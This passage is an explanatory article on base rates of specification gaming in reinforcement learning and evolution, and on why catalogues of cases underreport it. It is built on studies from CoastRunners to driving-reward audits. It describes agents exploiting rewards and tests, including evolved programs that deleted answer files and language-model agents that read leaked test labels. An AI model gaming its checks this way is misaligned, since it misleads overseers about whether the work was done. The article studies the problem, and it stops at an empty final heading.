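# How often reinforcement learning agents game their objectives, and how often it is reported

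## What is gaming, and what would a base rate count?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour by a computer program that satisfies the literal objective it was given but fails the purpose behind it. The idea comes up mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and in artificial evolution, in which many variants of a program compete and the best scorers produce the next generation. Dozens of examples from games, robotics and simulation show that gaming happens, but it is much harder to say how often it happens, partly because the question has several meanings.

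The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a video game or a simulated robot body and the floor beneath it. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment changes, and a fixed rule called the reward function returns a number. In *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory tutorial, the agent's goal is to maximise the total of those numbers. In artificial evolution, a fitness function plays the same part as the reward function. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. A rollout is a recorded episode, which a researcher can replay as video, though many people use "rollout" and "episode" interchangeably. A training run is one complete learning process, usually made up of many episodes. It produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions and is now usually a neural network.

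The best-known case of gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how OpenAI trained an agent on this score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. The points were a proxy reward, standing in for the true objective of winning the race. Circling in the lagoon was an exploit, a way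 of collecting the proxy reward without achieving the objective.

*Specification gaming*, a later account from DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward for intermediate steps that makes learning faster. In OpenAI's first-hand account, the researchers added no reward of their own and used the score that the game's makers had written for people. A tally of mistakes in reward design would therefore include the boat if it followed DeepMind's account, but might leave it out if it followed OpenAI's.

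Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour common and offer a catalogue of about 60 examples. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also calls it common and cites that catalogue. These examples give only the numerator of a base rate, which is the share of a defined population in which gaming occurs. Calculating that rate also requires deciding what the population consists of.

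### Reward functions, environments, runs and episodes

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a simple evolution strategy to train networks on eight Atari games. For their main comparison, they did three training runs per game and tested each run's final network in 30 episodes with slightly different starts. In Qbert, a game about hopping between platforms, one network completed the first level and then began jumping around, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked, the second level never started, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The cause was a bug in the game, which the researchers could not explain. The network triggered it in 8 of its 30 test episodes, and only one of the three Qbert runs has an average score high enough to be that network's. Counting only this bug gives the following rates.

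| What one counts | With the bug | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, each with its own score as reward | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Training runs | 1 | 24 | 4.2% |
| Test episodes, all networks | 8 | 720 | 1.1% |
| Test episodes, the one network | 8 | 30 | 26.7% |

All four figures are correct. Someone who wants to know whether Atari scores are safe to train on needs the rate per game, while someone about to start a single run needs the rate per run. The rate per game rises with the number of runs. If each run on some game had a 10 percent chance of finding an exploit, at least one of three runs would find it 27 percent of the time, and at least one of thirty would find it 96 percent of the time. Two teams could therefore publish very different rates per game for the same games and the same algorithm because one had more computers and could do more runs.

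Each Atari game comes with one score, so counting reward functions gives the same total as counting environments. The two counts differ in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, for which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards for four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Training on the flawed reward lowered the true reward for five of the nine reward functions (56 percent), in three of the four environments (75 percent). The researchers marked Riverraid as free of the problem, but also reported that some Riverraid agents exploited a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which earned a high reward for staying alive without shooting. If one gamed run is enough to count a reward function as gamed, the totals become six of nine reward functions and four of four environments.

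The same spread appears with language models. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with a shortcut planted in the data. All seven took the shortcut at least some of the time, so the rate of gaming was 100 percent when counted by agent, but it was 57.1 percent when counted by run.

### From a flaw to an entry in a list

Before a stranger can read about a case like the boat, five things have to happen. The reward function has a flaw; training finds the flaw; someone notices; someone reports it; and a collector puts the report on a list. Each event presupposes the one before, so the share of reward functions that end up as recorded cases is a product:

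P(recorded) = P(flawed) × P(exploited | flawed) × P(noticed | exploited) × P(reported | noticed) × P(listed | reported)

The upright bar means "given that".

P(flawed) is the share of reward functions that would reward behaviour the designer does not want, whether or not any agent tries it. Measuring this does not require training an agent. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measures it for programming tasks by checking whether a task's tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference solution.

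P(exploited | flawed) is the chance that training leads the agent to exploit the flaw, and it depends on the agent as much as on the reward. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks, the reward was average speed, a proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks let their car merge onto the highway, but larger ones parked it on the ramp, which kept traffic on the main road moving fast and left the parked car's passengers stuck. A flaw can also go unexploited. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes building about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and then having more trouble than expected getting reinforcement learning to produce any hacking.

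The product of these two probabilities is the base rate of gaming per reward function. The remaining three depend on what people do. P(noticed | exploited) would have been low for the boat if OpenAI had looked only at scores, because an agent that beats humans by 20 percent looks like a success. P(reported | noticed) depends on whether the person who saw the behaviour thinks it worth writing up. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, the robotics researcher Irpan (2018) admits to having been annoyed by the CoastRunners post at first because its point was "blindingly obvious". Anyone who feels that way about their own failed run will probably fix the reward without writing it up. P(listed | reported) depends on whether a collector finds the report and agrees that it belongs on the list.

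Epidemiologists have used this arithmetic for years. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012*, followed infections through five steps at hospitals actively looking for them. Of people with diarrhoea, 38.6 percent saw a doctor; doctors took samples from 45.3 percent of patients; laboratories cultured 29.9 percent of the samples; the culture detected the bacterium 87.5 percent of the time; and hospitals reported 61.1 percent of confirmed cases. No step lost much more than two thirds of the cases that reached it, but together they lost 97 percent, so one recorded case stood for about 36 real ones. Under ordinary passive reporting, where the tests were less sensitive and under a tenth of confirmed cases reached the authorities, one recorded case stood for about 415. Lists of gaming examples resemble the passive system because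 they grow when somebody happens to send in an example.

If every step has a number, the calculation can also run backwards, from recorded cases to real ones. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* (Desta, Ota and colleagues, 2023) did this and estimated 18 infections for each reported case. Gaming is more complicated because the steps that depend on people may filter out some exploits more than others. If people report a robot's funny fall ten times as often as a badly weighted penalty term, falls will dominate the lists even if both are equally common.

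### Where gaming begins and ends

Counting cases of gaming requires deciding which behaviours qualify, and the Atari networks of Chrabaszcz and colleagues show that this can be difficult. The Seaquest agent just played badly. It took its submarine to the bottom, shot left and right, hit the occasional enemy and died when the oxygen ran out. In Breakout the best network opened a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it to collect points quickly, a strategy most people would call clever. Other cases are harder to classify. A second Qbert policy lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the platform. The kill earned enough points to win back the lost life, and the agent kept repeating the manoeuvre rather than finish the level. In Alien the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to wait where new enemies appear. In SpaceInvaders it never missed the mother-ship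 that crosses the top of the screen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that agents in these last two games went after high-value rewards, "sometimes even at the cost of the main game objective".

The rate per game is three in eight if all of that counts as gaming, and one in eight if only the blinking platforms do. There is also a reasonable case for zero. Irpan praises Atari as a benchmark because the goal in every game is to maximise the score, and on that view a network that finds a million-point bug has done what its trainers asked.

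Krakovna and colleagues accept that finding a loophole is a sign that a learning algorithm works, if you are testing the algorithm, and a failure if you want the task done. Their example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from this case to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and proved pivotal in a game against Lee Sedol. They write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

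Gaming is also hard to separate from plain incompetence. Irpan describes a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, that was rewarded for forward speed. One policy learned to flip onto its back and push itself along. This earned reward but was not the intended running gait, so it could count as gaming under the usual definition. Irpan instead classes it as a poor local optimum, a mediocre behavior that training got stuck in, and reserves the term reward hacking for clever solutions that earn more reward than the intended one. Under this narrower definition, Irpan writes that "Reward hacking is the exception" and that getting stuck is much more common. This is a practitioner's impression from 2018 with no count behind it, but it shows that whether gaming seems common or rare can depend on the definition.

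The base rate also depends on how gaming is formally defined. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one while lowering the other. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and 2, so the pair is hackable. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom removes the problem, as long as the robot either cleans a room or skips it, without randomising. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can also randomise, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. On this definition P(flawed) is close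 to 100 percent for any realistic task, which makes it of little use to a designer.

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition with a threshold, because a mediocre result from optimising a proxy does not clearly show hacking. They compare the outcome with that of a base policy, a reference behaviour under which proxy and true reward correlate, such as a standard model of human driving. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy would. The test is usable, but the rate it gives depends on the base policy chosen. For example, an untrained robot arm stacks no blocks, so if it is the base policy, an arm that flips the red block instead of stacking it has not lowered the true reward and would not count as hacking.

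Studies that check large numbers of runs have to settle these questions in their instructions to judges. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had a language model help sort attempts to repair broken software systems by a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A run counts as an attempt at gaming at 0.3, which includes actions such as looking around for solution files, and as an exploit at 0.85. An exploit that also wins the reward counts as successful. The same runs therefore have three rates of gaming, and Fu and colleagues concede that their judges agreed poorly in some cases. Prasad and colleagues faced a similar difficulty on a task where the labels were coin flips, so that no honest method could beat 50 percent. Agents often read the test labels and used them to choose between models. The judges were told that reading labels was not gaming in itself if the leak did not carry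 over into the final submission. The gaming rate for that task was 16.3 percent, against 82.5 percent for the task with the most gaming. Even with those instructions, one judge found a rate of 11.7 percent on the coin-flip task and the other found 21.0 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, distinguishes exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the execution environment and skimping on qualities that nobody measures, and concludes that these "should not be pooled into one rate".

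## How does a case get into the published record?

An exploit that someone has noticed still has to be published before outsiders can learn about it. Two collections have publicized many of the exploits found in games, robotics and artificial evolution. One is a paper in which dozens of researchers shared anecdotes from their own experiments. The other is a public spreadsheet started by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. The compilers of both wanted striking, instructive examples, and how they gathered them affected which cases outsiders now know about.

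### Ninety stories from the mailing lists

Researchers in artificial evolution used to tell stories about their programs' odd behaviour, either in lab meetings or as comic relief in conference talks. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, put the stories in writing because word of mouth tends to garble or lose them. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, and the journal version, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), has 53 authors.

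The offer of authorship gave people a reason to submit cases. It also meant that named scientists were vouching for their own experiments, which makes the collection good evidence that the cases happened. But it can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur, because nobody knows how many people read the call, how many had a case but didn't submit it, or how many experiments lay behind the 90 submissions.

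Lehman and colleagues sort the anecdotes into four categories, and only two of them are gaming. In the first, the fitness function rewards something other than what the researcher meant. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground and got tall, rigid ones that gained speed by falling over. In the second, evolution exploits a bug. Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost at once got near-perfect scores. The controllers were applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. The third category covers legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected, and the fourth covers results that resemble something in biology, such as the parasites that appeared in Tom Ray's artificial world Tierra.

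The paper groups its stories under 27 headings, 11 of which are in the two gaming categories. Those 11 headings cover about twenty separate exploits. The one on automatic program repair covers three. A "repaired" sorting program always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. Another program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which every candidate got full marks. When the researchers limited processor time, programs evolved that slept forever.

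Most such stories had never appeared in print, and Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think subjective experience has no place in a paper. The surprising behaviour was usually irrelevant to the research question or made it harder to answer. Papers also conventionally present only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often enforce this. For example, one team was studying how evolved neural networks learn, within a lifetime, which foods are poisonous. The best networks ignored the food, because the researchers had always alternated food and poison and a network only had to reverse its last result. The researchers shuffled the order and carried on, and a fix like that may go unreported.

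Sometimes a result gets published because a colleague happens to recognize that it matters. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was puzzled by simulated organisms that kept a costly gene they should have lost. He thought this was an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that real genomes also have overlapping genes, which are hard to lose separately. This case is from the biology category, but an exploit can just as easily look like a software quirk.

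Asking for surprises also makes the most common exploits less likely to be included. Lehman and colleagues note that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do. An exploit that researchers see every month stops surprising them, so they stop reporting it as an anecdote. The collection's compilers write that selecting for something other than what you intended is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". Yet only 5 of the 27 headings are in that category, fewer than in any of the other three. If they are right, the collection underrepresents this kind of surprise.

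Lehman and colleagues suggest that someone could survey researchers on how often they experience surprise. This would at least give a known denominator, but it would also count pleasant surprises and, as they point out, still rely on self-reports. A survey to measure gaming would have to ask about it directly, including unremarkable cases.

### Krakovna's list

By 2018 there were several lists of AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, merged them into one spreadsheet and added a form so that anyone could submit more. Her sources included Irpan's essay and a list by the writer Gwern Branwen. The spreadsheet is for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and Krakovna decides whether a submission qualifies.

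The specification gaming spreadsheet had 30 examples in April 2018. Krakovna later reported that 20 more had come in through the form, and by April 2020 she and her colleagues counted around 60. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet that a third party stored in April 2024, has 62 entries. In *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, conducted by the research group AI Impacts, Krakovna cites over 70 empirical examples, though perhaps not all of them are in the spreadsheet.

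Of Irpan's examples, the boat race and the flipped Lego block are on the list. The upside-down HalfCheetah is not, which fits the rule, since Irpan describes it as a poor local optimum. If poor local optima are as common as Irpan believes, the rule excludes most of what goes wrong in reinforcement learning. That makes sense for a list of hacks, but the list is not a record of how training usually fails.

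Three stories that Irpan had heard from other researchers are missing too. In one, a simulated robot hand was supposed to hammer in a nail but punched it in with its own limbs. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the robot then threw the hammer at the nail. Irpan found the stories plausible but had seen no video of any of them. Every entry in the stored copy links to an original source, which a story passed on in conversation doesn't have.

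A link alone isn't enough to get a case into the spreadsheet, though. Irpan also describes a published case from Salesforce, whose researchers trained a text summariser directly on ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality. The summariser got the best ROUGE score of the models they compared, but it wrote fragments such as "Button has out-qualified." The researchers chose a different model. This looks like a clear hack, but it isn't in the spreadsheet either. Nobody has explained why. It may be chance, or it may be that a bad summary is less fun to look at than a robot.

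Some of the published cases are debatable. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip to tell two signals apart, and it needed parts that were connected to nothing else. Krakovna lists the circuit as gaming, while Lehman and colleagues class it as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. In the Atari game Elevator Action, an agent stayed on the first floor and killed the same enemy over and over for "a small amount of reward", according to the entry. That sounds more like a poor local optimum than a hack. Krakovna told AI Impacts that whether a language model is gaming its objective or merely lacks ability is also a judgement call.

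The credits in the stored copy suggest that getting a case listed depends a lot on who knows whom. Of the 62 entries, fourteen trace back to Lehman and colleagues, ten credit Gwern, and seven credit people who wrote the 2020 DeepMind post with Krakovna. Together these make up half the list. A few researchers sent in their own work. Peter Vamplew supplied a case from 2004, in which a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to shuffle backwards along a straight stretch rather than follow the curve ahead. An engineer who has seen the same thing in a warehouse, and who doesn't read AI safety blogs, would probably never hear of the submission form. The collectors also borrowed from one another, so finding the same case on three lists doesn't mean that three people found it independently.

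### Stories that people want to retell

Krakovna had spent only about ten hours on the list and was surprised by how widely it spread. The first reason she gives is that it is fun to read about AI systems that cheat in unexpected ways. She had seen many people post their favourite examples on Twitter. The standard format made the list easy to cite, and contributions from the public kept it current and gave people a sense of ownership. She concluded that safety outreach works better when it is fun and easy to engage with. The blog Boing Boing also called the list "incredibly fun-to-read".

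A video or image also helps a case get into the published record. Irpan came to appreciate the boat-race post while writing the essay because its video turned out to be the most compelling one of a badly specified reward. Other people then used the video in their presentations. The spreadsheet has a column for videos and images, and 28 of the 62 entries in the stored copy link to one.

Cases spread easily when they are short and funny. In one entry, the owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, connected it to a neural network and rewarded it for speed and for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back. Suppose instead that a controller for a chemical plant saves energy by letting the temperature drift slightly further than the operators would like. Explaining that takes a page about the plant, there is nothing to film, and the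 numbers look like a modest success. This behavior could be a hundred times as common as the Roomba's without appearing on any list.

The need for expertise filters cases in a similar way. Marc Schoenauer used artificial evolution to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological criterion, and it took an expert to see that they were absurd. Lehman and colleagues describe this case, but Krakovna's list, which includes other cases from their paper, omits it. The list also omits their lens design with a piece of glass over 20 metres thick, which is as funny as any case it includes, so amusement doesn't fully explain which cases get listed.

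Commercial cases are probably scarce simply because companies keep their work private. Irpan expected finance companies to be experimenting with reinforcement learning and thought they had good reason to keep quiet about it. A trading firm has even less reason to publish a reward function that went wrong. Abandoned projects also tend to go unreported. William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to help physicists find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model, got another physically impossible result and ended the collaboration. This case might never have been published without the call for anecdotes.

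A list of examples also leaves out repeats, because there is little reason to include the same example twice. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, observes that agents rewarded for movement often seem to learn to fall over. Hundreds of people may have watched a simulated walker do this, but an entry or two in the spreadsheet is enough to cover them all. A common exploit therefore gets about as many entries as a rare one.

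Gwern's main subject is a story good enough to spread without a source. In it, the army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. Gwern collected versions going back decades and found that they differ on almost everything, including whose tanks they were and whether the network had relied on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The story probably began at a talk in the early 1960s, where Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that the network might only be detecting brightness. Apparently nobody ever confirmed this, but people kept telling the story as fact, and even some writers who were sure it was a legend repeated it.

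Both of the main collections guard against made-up cases. Lehman and colleagues went to the original scientists, and Krakovna links to sources. Some of those sources are weak. The Roomba entry relies on a tweet, and another entry relies on a comment on the forum Hacker News about an image classifier that worked out the labels from where files sat on a hard drive. Both may well be true. But most entries rest on papers or on first-hand accounts from the researchers, so made-up cases are a much smaller problem for the record than missing ones.

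### Why the growth of the list is not a trend

Krakovna's list doubled in its first two years, partly because more people had heard of it. Around November 2018, she told readers that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions. This would have happened even if agents had been gaming their rewards at a constant rate, so the list's growth alone doesn't show that gaming was on the rise.

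Some of the new entries also described old events. Four entries in the stored copy credit anonymous submissions through the form, so they must have arrived after the list went public in 2018. One describes an artificial-life simulation from 1994, in which a species evolved to sit around, mate and eat its own children, because giving birth took no energy. Another describes strategy-game programs from 2008 that evolved ways to crash the game rather than lose it.

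Sorting the 62 entries by the date of their original source gives an even stranger trend.

| Date of original source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 10 |
| 2000–2012 | 6 |
| 2013–2016 | 12 |
| 2017 | 7 |
| 2018 | 15 |
| 2019 | 10 |
| 2020 | 0 |
| 2021 or later | 1 |
| No date given | 1 |

The dates on the list mostly reflect when collectors were looking and what was fresh in people's minds. The listed cases peak in the year the list appeared and almost disappear by 2020, but gaming had not died out. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) uses the boat as an early example, then describes many cases in language models from 2025 and 2026. Individual dates can also mislead. An entry marked 2018, about a tic-tac-toe program that made its opponents run out of memory, concerns a 1997 student competition and reached the list through Lehman and colleagues.

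Proportions within the list are just as unreliable. About 25 of the 62 entries (40 percent) involve artificial evolution. Without the 14 that trace back to Lehman and colleagues, it would be 11 of 48 (23 percent). Some of those 14 might have reached Krakovna another way, since several also credit someone else. Still, one email to some mailing lists may have nearly doubled evolution's share of the record without changing how often evolved programs exploit their fitness functions. The list is equally unreliable for judging whether simulator bugs cause more gaming than badly chosen rewards, or whether gaming is more common in robotics than in games.

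### "You can just close the loophole"

Krakovna says that people who hear a single example often respond that you could simply close the loophole. In some cases that has worked. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviours eventually produced properly repaired programs in the program-repair experiments. A single change fixed the food-and-poison problem.

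Other loopholes took longer to close. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then changed the score to how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which improved their measured jump height nearly tenfold by tipping over and swinging their foot into the air.

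Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the test's inputs. When he randomised the inputs, they evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, so they often passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

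Krakovna answers the objection by arguing that closing loopholes one at a time looks much less promising once you have seen 50 of them together. Any one of them can seem obvious in hindsight, but it is hard to believe that you would have thought of all 50. This is a good argument about foresight, since the designers of these objectives were mostly competent and still missed the loopholes. Lehman and colleagues also warn that hindsight makes other people's surprises look more predictable than they were. A designer who has patched every loophole on the list still has little reason to think that the next reward function is safe.

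The argument is much weaker as evidence of frequency. Fifty cases could have come from 500 projects, a rate of 10 percent, or from 50,000, a rate of 0.1 percent, and the list would look the same. The list is also varied partly because of how people compiled it. If everyone who had ever watched a simulated walker fall over had submitted that, the list would be much longer and more repetitive, and a reader might reasonably conclude that a few standard precautions would deal with most cases. That could even be true of gaming in practice. The list can't show whether it is, because an exploit gets one line whether it happened once or happens every week.

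## How often do experts write flawed reward functions?

To estimate P(flawed), the share of reward functions with a flaw, researchers can choose a set of reward functions without knowing whether anything went wrong and check each one. A list of exploits can't give this share because it includes only agents that misbehaved. Two studies have checked reward functions this way, one in published research on self-driving cars and the other in a laboratory exercise on a small grid. Both found flaws in more than half of the reward functions they tested. The studies are not fully independent, because Brad Knox, Peter Stone and Alessandro Allievi worked on both.

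### A crash against a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They included all 13 they could find at top robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, plus six from respected venues more focused on the car industry's problems. They picked ten "focus papers", arbitrarily by their own account, and tried to reconstruct each reward function in full, which usually required writing to its designers. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, the length of a time step, the conditions that end an episode and the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

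Their main test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, so a sound reward function should give it the higher total. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a simple example of a reward function that fails this test. A car earns 1 point for each stretch of road it covers and loses 1 point for crashing. If it covers four stretches and then crashes, it ends up with 3 points, while the parked car has 0.

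Knox and colleagues could apply the test to only nine of the ten reward functions, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total than the parked car. The units are arbitrary, so the totals below are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection with hidden traffic | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
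| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, paid by distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, paid by speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving, paid for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

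(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71. Their formula gives −2,342, and their later results match that number.)

In most rows, the penalty for crashing is tiny compared with the reward for moving. On the highway, the penalty is 10 points, which a car at top speed earns in about a third of a second. In the city task with a target speed, it is 1 point, which good driving earns in a tenth of a second. In the task that rewards distance, it is 0.00002 points, plus 2 for leaving the lane, while each metre of progress earns 1 point. The problem in the motion-planner task is instead that a stationary car loses about 10 points a second on balance, mainly because it misses its desired speed, so it loses as much by waiting five seconds as by colliding.

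These totals depend on assumptions about speeds and distances. For the highway paper, Knox and colleagues had to guess the length of a time step because the paper's first author did not know it. But the gaps are so wide that other reasonable guesses would be unlikely to change the order. There is a stronger case for excluding the racing game because, as Knox and colleagues point out, real safety standards don't apply there. Without it, six of eight reward functions fail. Knox and colleagues examined the nine papers outside the focus group less closely and thought a similar proportion would fail. The focus group is also small. If its nine reward functions were a random sample of driving rewards, the true share that fail could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 94 percent.

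All nine reward functions give the highest total to a successful drive, so an agent that could always arrive safely would have no reason to crash. The flaw starts to matter when the agent might fail to arrive safely.

### How many crashes are acceptable?

The two reward functions that passed put the three outcomes in the right order, but a reward function can do this and still favor unsafe driving. In one of Knox's examples, a successful drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds on 90 percent of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 points per trip, which is more than it would earn by staying parked.

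To find out how much risk a reward function accepts, Knox and colleagues calculate its indifference point. This is the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a drive. Rearranging gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The intersection task is a good example because its reward function is so simple. The car loses 0.01 points at every step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. A step lasts 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway costs 0.1 for the ten steps and 10 for the collision, a total of −10.1. A car that waits out the 20-second time limit loses 0.01 a hundred times and ends at −1. Therefore

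p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

At this point the car makes about five successful crossings for every crash (0.835 / 0.165 ≈ 5.06). The crossing is about 20 metres long, and a drive that ends in a crash covers half of it, so the car travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 20 ≈ 111 metres per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than once every 111 metres scores better than waiting.

The crowd-driving reward was the strictest of the nine, and it breaks even at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimated that a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still break even under this reward. Their crash rate for drunk teenagers is rough, since they took police-reported crashes for the age group and multiplied the risk by 37, but only an enormous error would change the conclusion. None of the nine reward functions required a car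 to drive more safely than a drunk teenager. The seven that failed the first test have no break-even point, because even a guaranteed crash scores higher than staying parked.

Designers may keep crash penalties small because an agent crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalties are large it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. Either approach would solve the problem in principle. Still, some of the seven teams may have known that their penalty was far too low to reflect what they wanted and used it because it helped the agent learn. Their reward functions would still be flawed, but the count doesn't necessarily show how many teams made a mistake.

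Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, though nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would often make the flaws worse. Knox calculates that with a common discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a reward 23 seconds away keeps only a tenth of its value. When the car sets off, a crash a minute into the drive would hardly count.

### Tuned until the agent behaves

Despite these results, when Knox and colleagues looked for loopholes that trained policies had learned to use, they found none that were blatantly catastrophic. They give one mild example, from the racing game, in which cars kept to the middle of the track rather than taking the fastest line. The reward function encouraged this, as its designers had noted.

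Knox and colleagues think the explanation may be trial-and-error reward design. A researcher writes a reward function, trains an agent, watches what it does, changes the reward function and repeats until the behaviour is satisfactory. If an early version had taught the car to drive in circles, the researcher would have seen this and fixed it. Eight author teams described their design process by email, and all eight had worked this way. Each started with a weighted sum of several terms, then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the agent learned to drive acceptably.

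This would explain how flawed reward functions can coexist with decent behaviour. Trial and error removes only the flaws that one particular algorithm finds in the time the researcher lets it train. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often train their final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, which gives it more time to find flaws that the earlier ones missed. The audit also covers only projects that worked well enough to publish. The reward functions that people wrote before any tuning were presumably worse.

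Trial and error also tends to add shaping rewards. In 13 of the 19 papers, Knox and colleagues were confident that the reward function rewarded how the car drove as well as the results. Some rewarded the car for staying in the centre of its lane or for overtaking, and one penalised it for changing lanes. Such guidance is usually sound, but a penalty for changing lanes can discourage the car from moving away from a driver who is swerving. Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Of the eight focus papers with shaping, none used such a method or reported the shaping separately from the true reward, and only two acknowledged the shaping.

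Trial-and-error reward design is also common outside driving research. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 22 (92 percent) had used trial and error. The respondents came from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, and all had designed a reward function in the past year. Half had been working on robotics.

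The survey also asked respondents whether they had seen their agent behave suboptimally after training. Seven of the 24 (29 percent) had watched it exploit a loophole and had changed the reward function to close it. This is a rare estimate of how often people notice gaming that is based on recent projects rather than anecdotes. With only 24 respondents, the true share among similar practitioners could be anywhere from 15 to 49 percent, and people who had a striking failure to report may have been more likely to respond. The figure also excludes loopholes that nobody noticed. Still, if the true share is even close to 29 percent, the 60-odd cases on Krakovna's list are a tiny fraction of those that researchers have seen and fixed.

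The same question can be used to check Irpan's impression that reward hacking is much rarer than getting stuck. Thirteen respondents had changed their reward function because the agent's performance levelled off too low, compared with the seven who had closed a loophole (they could tick both). Getting stuck was more common, but less than twice as common.

### Drinking forever

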